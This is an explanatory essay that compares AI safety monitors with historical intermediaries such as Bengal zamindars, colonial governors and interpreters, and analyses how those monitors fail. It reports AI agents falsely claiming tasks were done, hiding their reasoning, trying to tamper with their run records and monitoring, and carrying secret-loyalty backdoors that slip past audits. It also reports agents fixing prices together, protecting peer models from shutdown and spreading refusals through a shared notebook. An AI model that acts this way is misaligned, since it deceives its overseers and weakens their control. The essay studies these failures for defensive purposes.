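The reported rates come from the pressured versions, so they do not show how much the pressure contributed. A smaller test used 24 tasks on which Gemini 3.8 Flash had misled the user after an authority gave it an instruction at the start. When the instruction came two turns later, the model misled the user in 12 of 23. Some of that drop is probably due to chance, because the researchers had picked only tasks on which the model had already misled the user.

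Similar misreporting has occurred outside benchmarks. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to break a small group of agents that had their own email accounts and computers. In several cases, agents reported that a task was complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. For example, an agent reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. The study looked for examples of failure and did not estimate how often failures happen.

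### What the recipient can repair

A recipient with several sources can sometimes tell which one is lying. In August 2026, Anthropic tested this with an agent that had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. Four scripted scouts reported on overlapping parts of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Because of the overlap, a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

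The most capable model could catch a plausible lie only because the scouts' reports overlapped. Overseers who assign only one monitor to each part of the work save money, but they can't check one monitor's report against another's.

Another of Anthropic's experiments tested whether groups use facts that only one member knows. Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three points in favour of the first candidate, and each knows a different point in favour of the second. Each agent alone sees three points for the first candidate and one for the second, but together they have four points for the second and three for the first. They reach the right answer only if they mention their private facts and the others take them seriously.

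Groups running Mythos 5 chose the right option in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups running the other models did so in only 17% to 36%. These weaker groups did worse than the 50% expected from chance because the facts everyone shared pointed to the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. An overseer who received a weaker group's decision would see a majority vote after a discussion, with no sign that one member had known something that should have changed the outcome.

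Anthropic notes that an agent has to doubt a lying scout but listen to a lone colleague who contradicts the majority. Making agents more sceptical in general would therefore not solve both problems. People handle this partly through reputations, courts and peer review, but agents do not yet have anything comparable. Some rulers set up secret channels so that a lone report could reach them without going through the officials who decided which documents they saw.

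### Why written reasoning matters

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers monitor this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They warned that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour and might not remain possible.

A model's reasoning is usually less filtered than its final report, because the model writes the report for the user and training rewards reports that users like. It writes the reasoning to work through the task, and on a hard problem it may need to write down intermediate results, including failures. A monitor that reads the reasoning can therefore find things the report leaves out.

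The reasoning can still be incomplete or wrong. In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that its environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted this. Developers can also make the reasoning less reliable by rewarding a model for reasoning that the monitor approves of. The reasoning then becomes another report to a superior, with the incentive that Prendergast described.

A model's written reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to do the work and cannot easily control what goes into it. In March 2026, the lack of control seemed fairly secure, because OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that leading models had little ability to control their reasoning.

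By November OpenAI was less optimistic. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models whose initial training made them better at predicting text could do more without written reasoning, as could models with certain designs. It also found that trial-and-error training and training on text generated by other models could increase a model's control over what it wrote. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

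The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion in December from its tests of leading models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without written working. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often models do this without instructions.

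For now, written reasoning exposes serious problems. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own runs and weaken monitoring of internal work, but that their reasoning remained transparent as they did so. METR found no evidence that agents had successfully tampered with their reasoning.

Overseers outside the AI companies often see less of a model's reasoning than the companies do. *Beyond Training* (2026) records that in May 2026 OpenAI gave its customers summaries of its models' reasoning and withheld the original text. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models left the reasoning out by default. A customer who monitors agents built on these models may therefore see only a summary of their reasoning, or no reasoning at all.

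Zhang and colleagues tested a source of evidence that depends less on an agent's own account. They replayed transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to use that model's internal activity to recognise misleading reports. On runs by Gemini models, the probe for false claims caught 57% of the misleading runs when set to wrongly flag 2% of harmless turns, but only 19% when set to wrongly flag 1%.

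## How intermediaries come to serve other interests

An intermediary can report accurately to its overseers and still serve other interests. For example, a tax collector may hand over all the tax due but use the threat of eviction to take a second payment for himself. Capture, in which an interest other than the overseers' guides the intermediary's decisions, takes three forms.

| Whose interest | What makes it possible | Example |
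|---|---|---|
| The intermediary's own | It can keep part of what it handles, and the overseers cannot tell what a faithful intermediary would have delivered | Warrant chiefs who took bribes |
| That of the people it supervises | They can reward or punish it more reliably than the overseers can | A village chief who hides his neighbours' wealth from an armed group |
| That of an outsider, or of one faction among the overseers | This party controls the intermediary's appointment, pay, instructions or training, and the other overseers cannot see its influence | A governor who owes his post to a friend in the ministry |

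### Landlords in Bengal

The East India Company acquired the right to collect land tax in Bengal and Bihar in 1765. It made landlords, called zamindars, responsible for the tax on a village or group of villages, because collecting through them took little administrative machinery. In the Permanent Settlement of 1793, it fixed their payments forever. As Banerjee and Iyer explain in *History, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (2005), a landlord could set the terms for his peasants, evict those who did not pay him, and keep whatever remained after he had paid the British.

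Suppose a landlord collects 100 rupees and owes the government 90. If rising prices and better harvests later let him collect 200, he still owes 90. He now keeps 110 rupees instead of 10, and the government's share has fallen from 90% to 45%. Qing magistrates had to hide their surcharges, but a zamindar could grow rich within the rules because the government required only the fixed payment, which it could confirm he had made in full.

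In much of southern and western India, the British taxed each cultivator directly, and in parts of the north they taxed bodies that represented whole villages. The choice often depended on individual officials. In Madras, Thomas Munro argued that direct collection was the ancient custom and would raise productivity, protect peasants and secure the revenue. The Board of Revenue made almost the same claims for collecting through landlords. Munro travelled to London and won over the Company's directors, who ordered direct collection throughout the province after 1820.

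Banerjee and Iyer used these differences to compare 166 Indian districts between 1956 and 1987, after the colonial land taxes had ended. They estimated how much of each district had been outside landlord control in the 1870s or 1880s, and controlled for geography and the length of British rule. Non-landlord districts had 16% higher crop yields, 23% higher wheat yields and 43% higher fertiliser use than landlord districts. Their infant mortality was 40% lower.

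Poor land does not explain the gap, since the landlord districts had deeper soil and more rain. Among 35 neighbouring districts with different tax systems, the difference in yields was still 15%. The British mostly avoided landlord systems in areas they took over between 1820 and 1856, because Munro had set a precedent and opinion in Britain had shifted. Banerjee and Iyer therefore also used the date of conquest to estimate the effect of landlord systems, and these estimates were larger but much less precise.

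The gap in yields was small until 1965 and then widened, as Indian governments began to spend heavily on rural development. States dominated by landlord districts spent 29 rupees per person on development after 1965, compared with 49 elsewhere. Banerjee and Iyer suggest that resentment of the landlords made it harder for peasants and local elites to press together for schools and irrigation, but they could not test this directly.

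Their farming result may also depend on how they classified one region. They counted most of the Central Provinces as landlord territory, but Iversen, Palmer-Jones and Sen (2012), in *On The Colonial Origins of Agricultural Development in India*, argue from archival records that the system there was mixed and closer to village-based taxation. When they reclassified the region or left it out, the link between landlords and poor farming largely disappeared. The timing is in doubt too, because *British Colonial Institutions and Economic Development in India* finds that non-landlord regions were already ahead before independence.

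The lasting economic damage is therefore uncertain. The terms of the settlement are stronger evidence of capture. They gave landlords power over the peasants and let them keep any growth in rents, while the government checked only that the tax was paid.

### Governors with friends in London

Capture can also start at the top. Until 1930 the Secretary of State for the Colonies, a minister in London, chose colonial governors at his own discretion. *The Costs of Patronage* (Xu 2018) studies the effects of social ties between governors and the minister. Xu's 2017 draft describes the data, which cover 456 governors in 70 colonies between 1854 and 1966. Xu counted a governor as connected if he and the minister shared ancestors, were both aristocrats, or had attended the same elite school or university.

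Ministers changed about every three years, but a governor's term lasted six, so the same man in the same post could be connected to the minister one year and unconnected the next. Fixed differences in ability between governors therefore cannot explain the results. Governors earned about 10% more when connected, because ministers gave their connections better-paid colonies, which tended to be larger and closer to London. In a given post, a governor raised 4% less revenue while he was connected. *The costs of public sector patronage*, Xu's own summary of the research in Microeconomic Insights, attributes much of the shortfall to tax exemptions for the settler elite.

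Two kinds of capture seem to have worked together here. The minister favoured his connections when appointing governors, and they favoured some of the people they governed. London could judge a governor only on information he supplied, so its main controls were choosing governors well and dismissing those who failed, both of which were weakened when a minister appointed friends.

The gaps in pay and revenue disappeared after 1930, when a reform put appointments under an independent board. The Depression began at about the same time, but it could explain their disappearance only if it affected connected governors differently from the rest. Patronage may have done lasting damage. Xu (2019), in *The colonial origins of fiscal capacity*, finds that countries that had more patronage governors have less capacity to raise taxes today.

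### The Chancellor Trap

The zamindars and the connected governors had something to gain. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how a ruler can also lose control to intermediaries who never set out to take it. Niu separates the formal right to decide from the practical capacity to handle information and shape decisions. A ruler may keep the right but lose the capacity to the people who prepare his papers. Three episodes from Chinese history show how this happens.

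In 207 BC Zhao Gao, the chancellor of the Qin dynasty, presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials around him. Some stayed silent, some agreed with Zhao Gao and some said it was a deer. They all knew it was a deer, so their answers showed Zhao Gao who would contradict him. He later had those who had done so prosecuted, which showed the others that contradicting him was dangerous. The emperor could still question his officials, but he now had little reason to trust their answers. The historian Sima Qian recorded the story about a century later, under the dynasty that replaced the Qin, so it may be embellished.

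After the An Lushan Rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors needed to send military orders faster than the civil service could manage, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. Over time the eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. This meant they could influence his decisions without forging anything, because a report of famine could not affect his decision to approve a military campaign if it reached him afterward.

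Under the Ming dynasty, secretaries gained power by drafting the emperor's replies. The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to keep all authority for himself, and then could not get through the paperwork. Secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each document, and the emperor approved or changed it in red ink. He could approve a draft with a stroke of the brush, but giving a different answer meant going back through the case, so the draft usually became the decision. Some later emperors let eunuchs write even the red-ink responses.

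Zhao Gao meant to silence his rivals. But the Tang arrangement began as a sensible way to save time, even if the eunuchs later misused it, and the Ming secretaries gained influence just by writing good drafts.

Niu also looks for signs of the trap in modern data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, using whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, records at least one incident for each country in each year. Countries that moved more public services online were less likely to have a recorded incident the following year. A rise of 0.1 in the United Nations index of online services, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in that likelihood. With only 80 observations from ten countries, the estimate is also compatible with a fall of 21 points or a slight rise.

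Even if the pattern is real, it is weak evidence for the theory. The index measures online public services rather than reliance on AI intermediaries, and the database includes failures unrelated to government. Niu acknowledges that the data cannot show whether a country has fewer failures or whether fewer become public. The second is possible, since Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, Robodebt, and the Dutch childcare-benefits system both harmed people for years before the public understood the scale of the harm. But Niu chose these cases because they went wrong, so they are little help in estimating how often failures stay hidden.

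### When approval becomes routine

An AI monitor can combine the powers that intermediaries held under the Tang and Ming dynasties, because it chooses which transcripts people see, writes the summary and often proposes the verdict. Training can also reproduce the problem seen under the Qin if developers reward a monitor for agreeing with its reviewers.

The person at the end may have good reason to accept the proposed verdict. Suppose approving it takes one minute and checking it properly takes 20. If the monitor is wrong 2% of the time, a check is worth the extra 19 minutes only when an error would cost more than

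19 minutes / 0.02 = 950 minutes,

or about 16 hours of work. If the monitor improves and is wrong only 0.2% of the time, the threshold rises to 158 hours, nearly four working weeks. A reviewer who follows this rule will check less as the monitor gets better, and will eventually approve nearly everything. That is a reasonable use of the reviewer's time as long as the error rate is known. But the reviewer learns the error rate by checking.

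Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people use the power to refuse. In the experiment, 113 Americans who did not work in software supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action individually. For a second group, an AI model let harmless actions through and referred the rest to the participants. The third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

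| Group | Share of overreaching actions approved when asked | The same, without the call to the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 40% | 32% |
| AI model referred some actions | 46% | 40% |
| Wrote their own rules | 67% | 61% |

The last column leaves out an unrequested call to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed and many people would have welcomed. The second group's situation is the closest to that of an overseer with a monitor. The model had referred all seven overreaching actions to people in this group, and they still approved almost half of them. They spent about 12 seconds on each request.

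People in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, putting off most decisions until the moment of action. They then approved more than either other group. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected, though the experiment cannot show this. All three groups reported a high sense of control.

The participants were supervising a simulation and might have been more careful if their own money or messages had been at risk. Yan also decided what counted as overreach, and a person can approve an unrequested action because it seems useful. Even so, the results give reason not to treat a person's approval as proof that they checked the action.

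Users often have too little information to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make the consequences clear. For instance, a request to run a program called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the program does. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that steps can also be dangerous in combination. An agent that asks to read a salary file and later to send an email could leak everyone's pay, even though each request is harmless alone.

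*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the search company Perplexity named approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve, as a central weakness. It adds that Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause this fatigue deliberately.

Sending people more cases can make this worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes this from a model of a reviewer who gets tired, without testing real people. Suppose agents take ten dangerous actions in a day. One monitor refers 50 actions, including seven of the dangerous ones, and an alert reviewer stops 90% of those seven, or about six. A more cautious monitor refers 500 actions, including all ten dangerous ones, but the exhausted reviewer stops only 40% of the ten, or four. The cautious monitor would still look better in any test that left out the reviewer.

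Approvals given out of habit can also shape later decisions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or in a hurry. A developer who trains a monitor on those clicks as if they were preferences would teach it to approve the same actions.

### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who wants to check work also needs the skill to do it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation, that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same thing is happening to people who oversee AI agents. They cite experienced programmers who assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, or that code was correct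 because it passed its tests.

In the earlier calculation, lost skill makes each check slower. If a reviewer who is out of practice needs an hour instead of 20 minutes, checking a monitor that is wrong 2% of the time is worthwhile only when an error would waste more than 49 hours. The reviewer then checks less often and gets even less practice.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent. They list four things an overseer needs: knowledge of what the system can do, a view of what it is doing, real control over it, and the chance to step in before harm occurs. A pause button provides only some of the control, and a person who can't tell that something has gone wrong will not press it.

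Much of the evidence on lost skill comes from other kinds of automation. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time when an automated system misled them, although they had the information to catch the mistake. Those pilots trusted the system too much, which is different from losing the skill to fly. Mitchell and colleagues review earlier research and report no new measurements. Their argument is plausible, but confirming it firmly would require testing the same overseers before and after years of supervising agents.

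### Monitors with a hidden loyalty

Someone could also deliberately build or instruct a monitor to favour a particular person or group. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without the knowledge of its operators, auditors or users. The actor might be a foreign government or an executive at the company that made the model.

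A model can come to favour someone without anyone planning it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* notes that one widely used model systematically consulted a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to the paper, the model's developer, xAI, acknowledged that the behaviour was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of where it came from.

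In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained a secret loyalty into three sizes of an open model, Qwen-2.5, to see whether auditors could find it. The trained models behaved like ordinary assistants except under narrow conditions, when they encouraged users to take extreme and harmful actions that would benefit one politician. They did so in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger the behaviour, in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that lacked the trigger, and in at most 1% of those about other politicians.

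The auditors could question the models and read their answers, but could not inspect the models' internals. When they did not know which politician to ask about, five standard techniques found nothing in 3,150 responses, even though some of the auditors knew what triggered the behaviour. When they knew the politician's name, the most successful technique exposed the loyalty in 17% of attempts on one model and less often on the others.

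Checking the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate samples of the training conversations for anything concerning. It picked out the planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than when they made up a larger share. These examples openly encouraged harm, which must have made them easier to recognise. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists attacks that researchers have yet to test, including subtler methods of planting a loyalty.

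A disloyal monitor could be harder to catch than these models, because it could help the favoured person just by failing to flag misconduct that benefited them, without producing anything harmful itself. Suppose auditors test a monitor on 1,000 known cases of misconduct, two of which would help that person. If it catches 90% of the other cases and ignores those two, its score falls from 90% to 89.8%, which is too small a difference for anyone to notice.

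A monitor may not need special training to serve other interests. Someone who controls its instructions could add a line that exempts one project, or set the filter so that that project's transcripts never reach a person. Such a change is easier to find than a trained loyalty because it is written in plain text, but colleagues must be able to read the current instructions and see who changed them.

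Detecting the loyalty therefore depends heavily on access. A customer who sees only the monitor's reports is unlikely to detect it. The developer's staff can inspect the training data and instructions, unless the people responsible for the loyalty also control those records. In that case, the other overseers are like colonial taxpayers before 1930, when the minister who had appointed a friend also decided whether to dismiss him. These overseers need an auditor whom the people responsible did not choose and whose access those people cannot restrict.

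### No estate and no family

An AI monitor has no estate or family to enrich and cannot spend a bribe. This removes the zamindar's motive, and with it much of the corruption that troubled empires. A company could let a monitor handle millions of payments without worrying that it would steal to enrich itself.

A monitor with no ambition of its own can still serve other people's interests. The firm that sells it has income to protect and may prefer a monitor that rarely embarrasses customers, much as an auditor may go easy on the company that pays its fees. A faction can also plant a loyalty to itself in the monitor. A monitor might also favour the agents it watches without getting anything in return, for instance because it is a copy of them. Approval can also become routine without anyone having a motive, because a tired reviewer may accept a well-written summary without checking it.

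Because a monitor owns nothing, overseers also lack one clue that it has been captured. A magistrate who lived far beyond his salary gave investigators a reason to look into him, and settlers' tax exemptions appeared in the colony's laws. With a captured monitor, investigators would have to look for a pattern in what it failed to flag and ask who had benefited. They would need the transcripts it didn't flag as well as the ones it did. Niu proposes something similar for AI systems that gather evidence for officials: a record of what each system left out and why.

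## How monitors and the monitored collude

Collusion takes at least two parties, whereas a captured monitor may serve someone who knows nothing about it. Much of the economic research on collusion is about what a principal has to pay to prevent it.

### The price of an honest report

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, the economist Jean Tirole (1985) modelled collusion in a hierarchy with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. In one example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner sees only that the parts arrive. An engineer tests a sample and reports how many are faulty, and the owner pays the worker less when the number is high. If the engineer earns a fixed salary and the worker cannot secretly pay him, the engineer has no reason to lie, and the owner gets the information for the price of the salary.

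This changes if the worker can secretly pay the engineer. An honest report costs the worker money and gains the engineer nothing, so both do better if the engineer reports fewer faults and the worker shares the savings with him. Tying the engineer's pay to his report does not help, because he will choose whichever report earns the two of them the most in total. The owner has nothing to check the report against, so he might as well not employ an engineer.

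The principal is better off in Tirole's 1986 version, because the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it. As Mookherjee (2009) summarizes it in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, the agent knows whether conditions are good or bad. He gains if the principal mistakes good conditions for bad ones, since he can then work less. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the true conditions and sometimes finds nothing. If he finds proof that conditions are good, he can claim to have found nothing.

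Suppose that hiding this proof is worth *g* to the agent, and that a share *k* of a bribe's value survives the transfer. The rest is lost because the two have to conceal the payment or make it in some awkward form, such as favours. The agent will offer at most *g*, which is worth *k* × *g* to the supervisor. The principal can prevent the deal by paying the supervisor a reward *r* for revealing the proof, as long as

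*r* ≥ *k* × *g*.

If hiding the proof is worth 100 to the monitored party and a bribe keeps 60% of its value when it reaches the monitor, the monitor's reward for reporting must be at least 60 to prevent collusion. In Tirole's 1986 version, the bribe loses no value, so the reward would have to be at least 100.

The principal can sometimes offset the cost of the reward by lowering the supervisor's basic pay. Suppose the supervisor finds such proof in one case in ten and would accept 20 per case for the job. The principal can pay him 14 per case plus 60 whenever he reveals proof, which averages 20. But this makes his income less predictable, so if he dislikes risk, he will want more than 20 on average. If he found proof in half of all cases, his basic pay would have to be −10 to keep the average at 20, and he would owe money whenever he found nothing. Few people would take that job, so the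 principal would have to pay more.

If a supervisor does not mind risk, the principal can sell him the whole enterprise for a fixed sum. The supervisor then loses his own money whenever the agent hides output. Bengal's zamindars were in roughly this position under the Permanent Settlement, and had little reason to help a peasant hide part of the harvest.

The principal can also reduce the agent's gain from concealment by making his pay depend less on results. Halving the gain to 50 halves the supervisor's reward to 30, but the agent then has less reason to work hard. The threat of collusion can therefore be costly even if nobody takes a bribe, because the firm pays its supervisors more and gets less work from the people they supervise.

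Tirole thought most of these hidden transfers would not be money. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a French accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found it very hard to learn from foremen what was happening in their workshops, because they usually sided with the workers. Tirole also predicted that organisations would respond with impersonal rules, which leave supervisors fewer decisions they could trade for favours.

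A supervisor who always sides with the agent can still be useful. He has no reason to hide proof that conditions are bad, since it helps the agent, so Mookherjee describes him as playing an "advocacy" role. Suppose that conditions are good half the time and that the supervisor finds proof of the true conditions in 80% of cases, but always hides it when they are good. When he says he found nothing, the chance that conditions are good is

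0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83%.

A principal who knows that a human monitor is biased can learn a lot from the monitor's silence. Overseers learn much less from the silence of an AI monitor that reports only problems, because it is normally silent. If the monitor had to produce positive evidence that a run was safe, overseers would notice when it didn't.

### Adding an outside auditor

Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, add a second, external auditor to this kind of model. He must be paid but never colludes, whereas the internal auditor is free but may collude with the manager he audits. They find that the best contract may include random external audits.

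The earlier example shows why a few such audits can be enough. Suppose that an external audit takes place with probability *q*, always uncovers hidden proof, and leads to a penalty *F* for the internal auditor who hid it. The manager now keeps his gain only if no external audit occurs, so he offers a smaller bribe, and the internal auditor has something to lose. The reward for honesty needs to be only

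*r* ≥ *k*(1 − *q*)*g* − *qF*.

With a penalty of 100 and external audits in 20% of cases, the reward falls from 60 to 28. With audits in 37.5% of cases, it falls to zero. Whether the audits save money depends on their price.

Punishing the manager more severely, by contrast, raises the reward needed. If exposure would cost him 200 instead of 100, he will pay up to twice as much to avoid it, and the reward has to rise from 60 to 120. Kofman and Lawarree conclude that maximum deterrence is undesirable even when punishments have no upper limit and auditing is free. But the auditors are worth using only if the manager has a good deal to lose.

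The result depends on the assumption that the external auditor never colludes. In practice, an auditor can become an insider after enough years with the same client.

### Interpreters in French West Africa

Colonial officials who did not speak the local language depended on employees who did. *'Circle of Iron'* (Osborn, 2003) studies such employees in French Guinea and French Soudan (now Mali) in the 1890s and early 1900s. Well-placed interpreters and other African staff often controlled what information passed between French officials and the people they governed. According to an administrator cited in *The Invisibility of the African Interpreter* (Garane, 2015), many interpreters tried to keep Europeans from speaking directly to people who might reveal what the interpreters wanted to hide.

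That administrator may have been blaming his staff for his own ignorance. M'bayo, another scholar whom Garane quotes, thinks the picture of the dishonest interpreter is exaggerated, partly because it relies on Amadou Hampâté Bâ's book about an interpreter named Wangrin, which M'bayo considers fiction. Garane defends the book as an accurate record.

*Interpreting Colonial Power in French Guinea* (Osborn, 2006) draws on colonial archives to describe the partnership between Ernest Noirot and his interpreter, Boubou Penda. In 1897 Noirot became the first French resident in the Futa-Jallon, an Islamic state in what is now Guinea. Boubou had started as his house servant, and they worked together for almost 20 years. Noirot told both French and African listeners that Boubou's words were Noirot's own. People who wanted an audience, a favourable judgment or an office had to give Boubou gifts. He earned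 30 francs a month, but a fellow interpreter once saw him counting two sacks of gold.

Noirot received at least one early warning about Boubou. In 1899 an official named Rauch wrote to him that Boubou had delivered an order, supposedly from Noirot, for a village to hand over goats. Rauch assumed that Noirot knew nothing about it. Noirot refused to believe him, reprimanded him and made his anger widely known, so other officials could see what would happen to them if they complained about Boubou.

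The partnership lasted until 1905, when a new governor, Frézouls, broke it up. He was the first governor of Guinea with no previous ties to the colony. By then whole villages were leaving the Futa for British territory, and no interpreter could easily hide that. Frézouls believed he could not investigate while Noirot and Boubou were nearby, so he demoted Noirot and sent him on a long mission to the interior. Noirot had Boubou smuggled to Senegal. The resident who had replaced Noirot in the Futa learned of his suspension while on leave in France. Frézouls invited the pair's most powerful ally, the chief Alfa Yaya, to the capital, then had him arrested and deported. He sent inspectors to take testimony only after that.

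The witnesses contradicted the official account of important decisions. Noirot had explained that he replaced the Futa's ruler, Oumarou Bademba, in 1898 because the office was supposed to alternate between two families. Bademba testified that he had refused to give Boubou a noblewoman in marriage, and that Boubou had threatened to have him deposed. According to the testimony, Boubou also abducted and raped the woman. Bademba's successor listed the gifts he had given Boubou in return for support.

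The inspectors probably learned so much because the people who could punish witnesses had already gone. The testimony may not all be true, since Bademba had lost his throne and the inspectors worked for a governor who wanted Noirot out. Boubou was found and imprisoned, and he died in prison after neglect and lack of food, without testifying against Noirot. The investigation then fizzled out.

Osborn leaves open whether Noirot colluded with Boubou and profited from his demands, or was deceived by him and did not know about them. Noirot's superiors would have received much the same reports in either case, and for years they praised his work.

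Breaking up the partnership also hurt the governor. Guinea's established officials and residents resisted him, the French press turned against him, and his superiors removed him after two years. Noirot returned to the colonial service in 1908.

Camille Guy, a senior French official, wrote in 1922 that his interpreter had falsified witnesses' statements and that he would have committed a "monstrous" injustice if his household servant had not told him in time. Interpreters also gradually lost some of their power as more people learned French. The novelist Ahmadou Kourouma, whom Garane quotes, recalled that the interpreter had been the real administrator before Africans could speak, read and write French.

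### Agents that fix prices

AI agents can coordinate without bribes or years of acquaintance. In experiments Anthropic described in August 2026, three to eight agents played a Bertrand pricing game, in which competing sellers repeatedly set prices. Each seller paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One agent pointed out in the first round that a price war would only reduce everyone's margin, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

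A simplified version of the game shows why they did not need messages. Suppose three sellers share 90 customers, who always buy from the cheapest. If all three charge 14, each sells to 30 customers at a profit of 4 per sale and makes 120 per round. A seller who cuts the price to 13.99 wins all 90 customers and makes about 359, but in the next round the others match the cut or go lower, and soon nobody earns much. Three rounds at the high price bring each seller 360, so sellers who expect to keep playing have reason to keep the price at 14. With eight sellers, each would make only 45 per round and would need eight rounds at the high price to match the gain from a single cut.

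Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because sellers competing as hard as possible would also end up at the same price, just above 10. Profits would distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic does not report them. The agreements on minimum prices are much clearer evidence.

The sellers were all peers, and no monitor took part, so the game shows that agents under supervision could coordinate with one another, but not that a monitor would join them.

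*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) studies a similar game but adds a second AI model that reads the sellers' reasoning. The sellers ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open model that writes out its reasoning. They tended to settle on high prices without any explicit agreement, even when instructed not to collude. The researchers could also steer the sellers towards extreme collusion or strong competition, and the second model could not detect the difference from the written reasoning.

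The second model acted as a monitor and could not find the evidence, but nothing suggests that it colluded with the sellers. Overseers receive a reassuring report whether a monitor colludes or misses the evidence. An auditor could still compare prices with costs, just as the governor in Guinea could see that villages were emptying, no matter what his residents wrote.

The researchers recommend that before firms use such agents to set prices, they should have to show from the agents' behaviour in realistic simulations that they do not undermine competition. A simple game may exaggerate the danger, because real demand is uncertain and real firms have different costs. But they note that real markets also have features that make coordination easier, such as predictable seasons and a stable set of competitors. Which matters more probably varies from market to market. In preliminary tests, the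 researchers also steered agents towards competitive prices, so high prices are not inevitable.

### Protecting another model

Sellers who keep prices high all make money. Researchers ran experiments in 2026 on a different kind of favour they call peer-preservation, where models protect other models from shutdown.

Whether this counts as collusion by a monitor depends on the protecting model's job. If it only works alongside the other model, the two are peers. If people rely on its assessment to decide whether to shut the other model down, it is in the position of Tirole's supervisor, and the other model doesn't need to bribe it. In the earlier formula, *k* would then be the weight the monitor gives to the other model's survival. With a weight of 60% and a loss of 100, the reward for an accurate report would still have to be at least 60.

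Blocking secret payments would not help against this kind of favour, because the agent pays nothing. Milder penalties might help, because Kofman and Lawarree's point about punishment applies here too. A monitor with this tendency has more reason to hide a fault if reporting it leads to permanent shutdown than if it leads to a pause while people investigate.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a case from actual use in which refusals spread among agents through a shared notebook, and nobody noticed for three days. This was also coordination among peers, though it may not have been collusion in the strict sense, because agents can copy a refusal they have read without trying to hide anything. The delay is still worrying because the notebook held a written record of the agents' influence on one another. More generally, a monitor that watches each instance alone can miss harm that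 is divided among several of them.

### Whether different systems can keep one another honest

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in a 2022 essay that overseers can prevent collusion even among extremely capable AI systems. He was responding to the view that several such systems would inevitably act as one. He argued that collusion becomes harder as the number of participants grows and as their abilities, knowledge and roles become more varied. Developers control most of these factors, since they can train systems differently, give them different tasks, limit what they know about one another, and have some systems look for faults in what others propose.

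Suppose a plan stays hidden only if all ten monitors that see it keep quiet, and each has an 80% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If they are copies that always make the same choice, it is still 80%. The benefit depends on how differently the monitors behave, so using ten products with different names may help much less than the 11% figure suggests, especially if they also make the same mistakes without coordinating. The overseers must also believe the one monitor that speaks up, unlike Noirot, who did not believe Rauch.

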